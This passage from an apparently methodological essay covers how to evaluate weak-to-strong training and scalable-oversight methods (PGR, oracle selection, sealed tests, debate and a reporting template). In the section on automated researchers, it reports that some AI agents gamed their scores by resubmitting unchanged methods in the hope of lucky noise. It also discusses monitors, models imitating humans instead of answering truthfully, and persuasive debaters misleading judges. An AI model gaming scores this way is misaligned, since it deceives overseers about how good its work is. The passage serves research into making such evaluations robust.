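The ceiling model needs tuning too, because PGR divides by the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the true distance is $g$ and poor tuning leaves the ceiling $u$ points too low, then

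$$\text{reported PGR}=\text{true PGR}\times\frac{g}{g-u}.$$

In a hypothetical experiment, the supervisor scores 60%, naive training 66%, a new method 70% and a well-tuned ceiling 80%. The students are the same in every row of the table, and only the quality of the ceiling changes.

| Ceiling accuracy | PGR of naive training | PGR of new method | Apparent improvement in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (well tuned) | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
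| 77% | 35% | 59% | 24 points |
| 75% | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| 72% | 50% | 83% | 33 points |

Training the ceiling model badly makes the new method appear to recover five-sixths of the gap instead of half. Both methods' performance gap recovered (PGR) grows by the same factor, so their ranking within the experiment doesn't change, but comparisons between papers become unreliable. Errors of this size are plausible, since the two Π-Model-era baselines that supposedly used the same network on CIFAR-10 differed by 14 points. If the true gap were 20 points, a ceiling 14 points too low would more than triple every PGR.

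"Equal tuning" means something slightly different here than it did in 2018. The ceiling is meant to represent training with ground truth, so researchers may tune it on ground-truth labels, but they should tune the student without them, using the same number of trials. If researchers wrongly pick the ceiling by its test score, the ceiling will be slightly too high and PGR slightly too low, which is safer than overstating PGR.

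Any improvement that doesn't depend on weak labels should also be applied to the ceiling model. In their reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues gave both the students and the ceiling model extra training on the text of conversations. Otherwise, some of the students' gain relative to the ceiling would have come from the extra training rather than from better use of the supervisor.

Oliver and colleagues also wanted transfer learning as a baseline, because practitioners would try it. For a large language model, the obvious counterpart is prompting. Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt on seven language tasks. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive fine-tuning, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss did better still. For a prompted baseline, someone also has to choose the prompt, which Perez and colleagues point out is even harder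 with no labels than with a few.

### Training on the validation labels

Weak supervision looked worst when compared with training directly on the labels that researchers had used only for model selection. This comparison assumes that those labels exist in the real application and that the user is free to train on them.

Developers can often get a few ground-truth labels. A software company that wants a model to review code, for example, could pay specialists to check 100 changes. A study of this situation should report how well the student performs when trained only on those 100 labels, and when trained first on weak labels and then on the 100. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the second procedure as a baseline for any method that needs extra ground truth.

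If the experiment represents tasks that no person can judge, the direct-training baseline has no practical counterpart, because nobody would have labels to train on. Nobody would have labels for early stopping either, so researchers who leave out the baseline for this reason can't then use ground truth to choose the checkpoint.

A user who fears that a student has learned the wrong thing may also want to keep some trusted labels out of training for a final check. This mattered less in the earlier fields. If the student gets 100 randomly chosen questions right, she can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 3%. Once she has trained it on those questions, a perfect score on them is much weaker evidence. The standard objection, that validation labels would be better used for training, is only about accuracy. For a user deciding whether to deploy the student at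 all, the check could matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

### Choosing settings on tasks that people can check

Perez and colleagues saw more promise in choosing settings with data from other tasks than with five examples from the target task. The equivalent here is to tune on tasks that people can check and apply the same settings to harder ones. Users could do this too, but it works only if the settings that suit the easy tasks also suit the hard ones.

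According to Oliver and colleagues, one condition that favours semi-supervised learning is that the labelled examples are a random sample from the unlabelled pool. The tasks that people can check are the easy ones rather than a random sample of all tasks, and the purpose of the experiment is to study that difference.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the validity of a similar proposal, choosing hyperparameters on an external dataset, depends on how closely the datasets are related. Their own results show that this approach can succeed or fail. The next table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain.

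| Source of the validation images | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| The training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain (oracle selection) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads by nearly 12 points with oracle selection, but the lead vanishes when the validation images come from the training domains, and both methods score close to chance on this two-label task. This happens because colour predicts the label differently in each domain, so a setting that relies on colour does very well on the training domains and fails on the test domain.

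With ordinary training, validation images from familiar domains were nearly as useful as those from the test domain on five of the other six datasets, where results differed by at most 1.4 points. The exception was a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, where using test-domain images (oracle selection) improved results by 5.5 points.

Weak-to-strong training could well resemble Colored MNIST. Burns and colleagues describe a concern from earlier theoretical work that a model might learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. People are usually right on easy questions, so both behaviours produce the same answers and the same score. Tuning on these questions therefore gives no reason to prefer the setting that produces a truthful model, and might even favour imitating people if that is easier to learn.

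The published results also give little reason to assume that tasks behave alike. Burns and colleagues found that naive training recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks as students grew, often over 50% with the largest ones. On chess, larger students recovered less, and on reward modelling the share recovered almost never exceeded 20%. A researcher who had tuned a method on the language tasks would have had a poor idea of what to expect on the other two.

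One partial remedy is to validate on tasks of intermediate difficulty. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* uses a separate validation environment and, in some experiments, gives it a misleading correlation whose strength is between those in the training and test environments. A weak-to-strong study could similarly tune on easy problems, check the settings on harder problems that specialists can still solve, and only then move to the hardest. But the clinical researchers constructed the correlations themselves, so they knew how the validation environment compared with the test environment. Nobody can be as confident that a task is intermediate when the hardest tasks are beyond human judgement.

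When all the answers are known, researchers can at least measure how much performance they lose by choosing settings on easy tasks. They could choose one setting using the easy half of a dataset and another using ground truth from the hard half, then compare both on new hard questions. If the difference grows steadily with difficulty, that would be a reason not to trust settings from easy tasks on even harder ones.

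A known error rate in the weak labels could replace some validation labels, as Zhu and colleagues suggested, but nobody knows a human supervisor's error rate on the hard tasks. An estimate from easy tasks would probably be too low.

### Methods that come without a selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Any way of choosing them assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and different algorithms make different assumptions. They conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for selecting its hyperparameters, and that whoever proposes the algorithm should specify that rule.

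The argument seems even stronger for weak-to-strong methods. In domain generalisation, a careful user could often work out a missing rule by labelling a few test images, but a user with no ground truth can't do this. Even a simple rule such as "use a weight of 0.5, train for two passes and keep the last checkpoint" is complete, and anyone can follow it.

Oracle selection can be legitimate when a researcher wants to know what a student could reach, and whether weak labels can bring out an ability that the strong model already has. A bad selection rule could hide the answer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results for incomplete methods as stepping stones, provided that researchers label them as oracle results, limit access to the test domain, and don't compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle. They note that without a limit on access, a researcher could train on the test domain.

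A positive oracle result supports the claim that at least one setting the researcher tried works well. For example, IRM's 70.2% shows that it can produce a classifier that relies less on misleading colours, but not that a user would find the setting that does so. A setting outside the search might do better, so the result isn't a strict upper limit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their own oracle results could be optimistic or pessimistic for this reason.

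Negative results under oracle selection can be more useful than positive ones. If a method doesn't help even when researchers use ground truth to pick its best setting from a wide search, a user without ground truth has little reason to try it. The best specialised algorithm beat ordinary training by only half a point under oracle selection, averaged over all seven datasets.

The gap between an oracle result and an ordinary one also shows how much a better selection rule could gain. Burns and colleagues found a 10-point difference in PGR between their two stopping rules, which is a fair measure of the PGR lost by stopping on weak labels. This figure would be misleading only if someone added it to the method's reported score.

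### A sealed test for automated researchers

Perez and colleagues recommended scoring a finished method on the test set without trying it on a validation set first, and running ablations only afterwards. They thought benchmarks might have to keep large test sets private to enforce this. The advice is more important when agents can try hundreds of methods in two days.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes in detail the follow-up search for ways to correct unwanted behaviour. For each of ten kinds of behaviour, such as deception or flattery of the user, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small model, and a separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks. The agents saw these scores but not the test questions. The researchers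 also held out another benchmark and had the operating system block the agents' access to its data.

The researchers then took the leading methods on the agents' leaderboard and picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. They state explicitly that this made the benchmark a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, an auditing tool that holds open-ended conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, because it had played no part in choosing the method. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and length of conversation.

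They also report held-out benchmark scores for a different method, the one that topped the agents' leaderboard. Those scores hadn't influenced the choice of method, so they still provide a fair test. The method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

The tests on larger models are a little less clean, because the researchers used the method that had scored highest on the held-out benchmark, and the published comparison scores it on that benchmark again. If five equally good methods were in contention and any two differed in correctness on 10% of about 200 examples, luck would raise the winner's score on the original model by about 1.8 points. Some of that luck might carry over to a larger model, but probably not much, so this seems a minor flaw.

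The agents' own leaderboard scores are more doubtful. If 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare the agents with 28 experienced human researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours the people worked on. The people had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, so they got one attempt, compared with roughly 150 for the agents. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison.

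Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A monitor can miss such attempts, but a sealed test still protects against them because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat on new questions.

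Whether a benchmark counts as sealed depends on how the experiment uses it. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time using Petri scores to guide the search. The best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was now the validation set, the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

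The held-out benchmarks were also deliberately narrow, since each had to test the same underlying behaviour as the agents' benchmarks in a different setting. For example, Chen and colleagues distinguished lying under pressure from following an instruction to lie, and tested only for the first. This is a sensible way to measure whether a correction carries over to new situations, but it can't show whether it helps with other forms of deception.

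Using a range of tasks also mattered during development, because methods that agents optimised on a single benchmark didn't generalise. For the same reason, researchers who tune a weak-to-strong method on checkable tasks should probably use several dissimilar ones.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to behaviour that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. If nobody can judge a task, the sealed test has to use another task as a stand-in. That test should be large enough to detect the improvement researchers care about. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points and exactly one of two students is right on 10% of questions, detecting a 10-point difference in PGR with 80% power takes about 2,000 questions. A 5-point difference takes about 7,800.

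### Debate, critique and sandwiching

Scalable oversight, unlike weak-to-strong training, aims to improve the supervision. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks one. In critique, a model points out flaws in another model's work to help the judge. Sandwiching studies place a model between non-experts, who try to get good answers with its help, and experts, whose answers show how well the non-experts did. Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles sandwiching.

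Researchers need known answers to test whether these methods work, and those answers can influence the methods in the same ways as in few-shot and semi-supervised learning. The table gives examples of choices that a user could reproduce and similar choices that would be oracle selection.

| Choice | A rule the user could follow | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the debate judge's prompt | Best accuracy on easier questions with known answers | Best accuracy on the hard questions in the reported result |
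| Number of debate rounds | A number fixed in advance by cost | The number at which the judge is most often right on the hard questions |
| Training checkpoint of the critic | Most deliberately planted errors found | Most errors found that only experts could confirm |
| Instructions to non-experts in sandwiching | Best results on practice tasks that the user can grade | Revisions made after experts grade the main task |

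Planted errors are a convenient source of ground truth because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. Users can also plant errors in their own material, so researchers who use them to choose settings don't gain an unfair advantage. But an error that a person can invent may be easier to spot than one that a capable model makes by itself, so researchers again risk choosing settings that suit easy tasks and not hard ones.

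Debate has many settings to choose from. Suppose a researcher tests all 48 combinations of four judge prompts, three numbers of rounds and four debater checkpoints on the same 400 questions. Assume that debate makes no difference on average, that the judge's accuracy is about 80%, and that the combinations' true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points. Under the simple normal model of selection, the winning combination would score about 6 points higher than a judge working alone with one untuned prompt. Roughly half of that lead would be luck, but the rest would persist on fresh questions, so a sealed test wouldn't be enough to show that debate had helped.

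A fair baseline would use the same judge without a debate and let the researcher choose from 48 prompts. That may seem excessive for a simple baseline, and a researcher could reasonably reduce the number of debate settings instead. Fixing the number of rounds and the checkpoint beforehand would leave four judge prompts each for the debate and the baseline.

Choosing the protocol without known answers is also difficult. Persuasive debaters can make judges confident and unanimous about a wrong answer, so choosing the number of rounds by the judge's confidence, or by how often several judges agree, introduces the same kind of bias as using agreement with weak labels. Testing on more questions won't correct it.

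None of this implies that researchers in a particular debate, critique or sandwiching study chose their settings using the same answers they later used to calculate their reported results. To find out, a reader needs to know how many versions the researchers tried and which questions they used to compare them. Even a full description of the final protocol doesn't include this information.

### A reporting template

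The entries below are for an invented experiment in which a small model labels steps in a mathematical proof as valid or invalid, and a larger student model learns from those labels.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation the experiment stands for | Reviewers can check school-level proofs but not university-level ones |
| Ground-truth labels to train the supervisor | 5,000 school-level steps, standing in for what the reviewers know |
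| Weak labels to train the student | 20,000 university-level steps |
| Ground-truth labels to choose settings | 500 school-level steps, which reviewers could supply |
| Ground-truth labels during design | 1,000 university-level steps, used for 12 rounds of scoring; reviewers could not supply these |
| Label budget | 6,500, including 1,000 that the intended users would not have |
| Settings tried | 16 each for naive training, the new method and the ceiling |
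| Checkpoint | The last one, after two passes over the data |
| Ground-truth labels for the ceiling | 20,000 for training and 2,000 for tuning, all university-level |
| Sealed test | 4,000 new university-level steps; five models, each scored once |
| Accuracy | Supervisor 62%, naive training 69%, new method 72%, ceiling 82% |
| PGR | Naive training 35%, new method 50% |
| Uncertainty | The new method leads naive training by 3 points of accuracy (95% interval: 2 to 4), with the two students differing in correctness on 10% of steps |
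| Oracle result, reported separately | 74% accuracy and a PGR of 60%, with the best of the same 16 settings chosen on the ceiling's 2,000 tuning labels |
| Claim | With settings chosen on school-level proofs, the new method recovered half of the gap on university-level ones; its design also drew on 1,000 labels that reviewers would lack |
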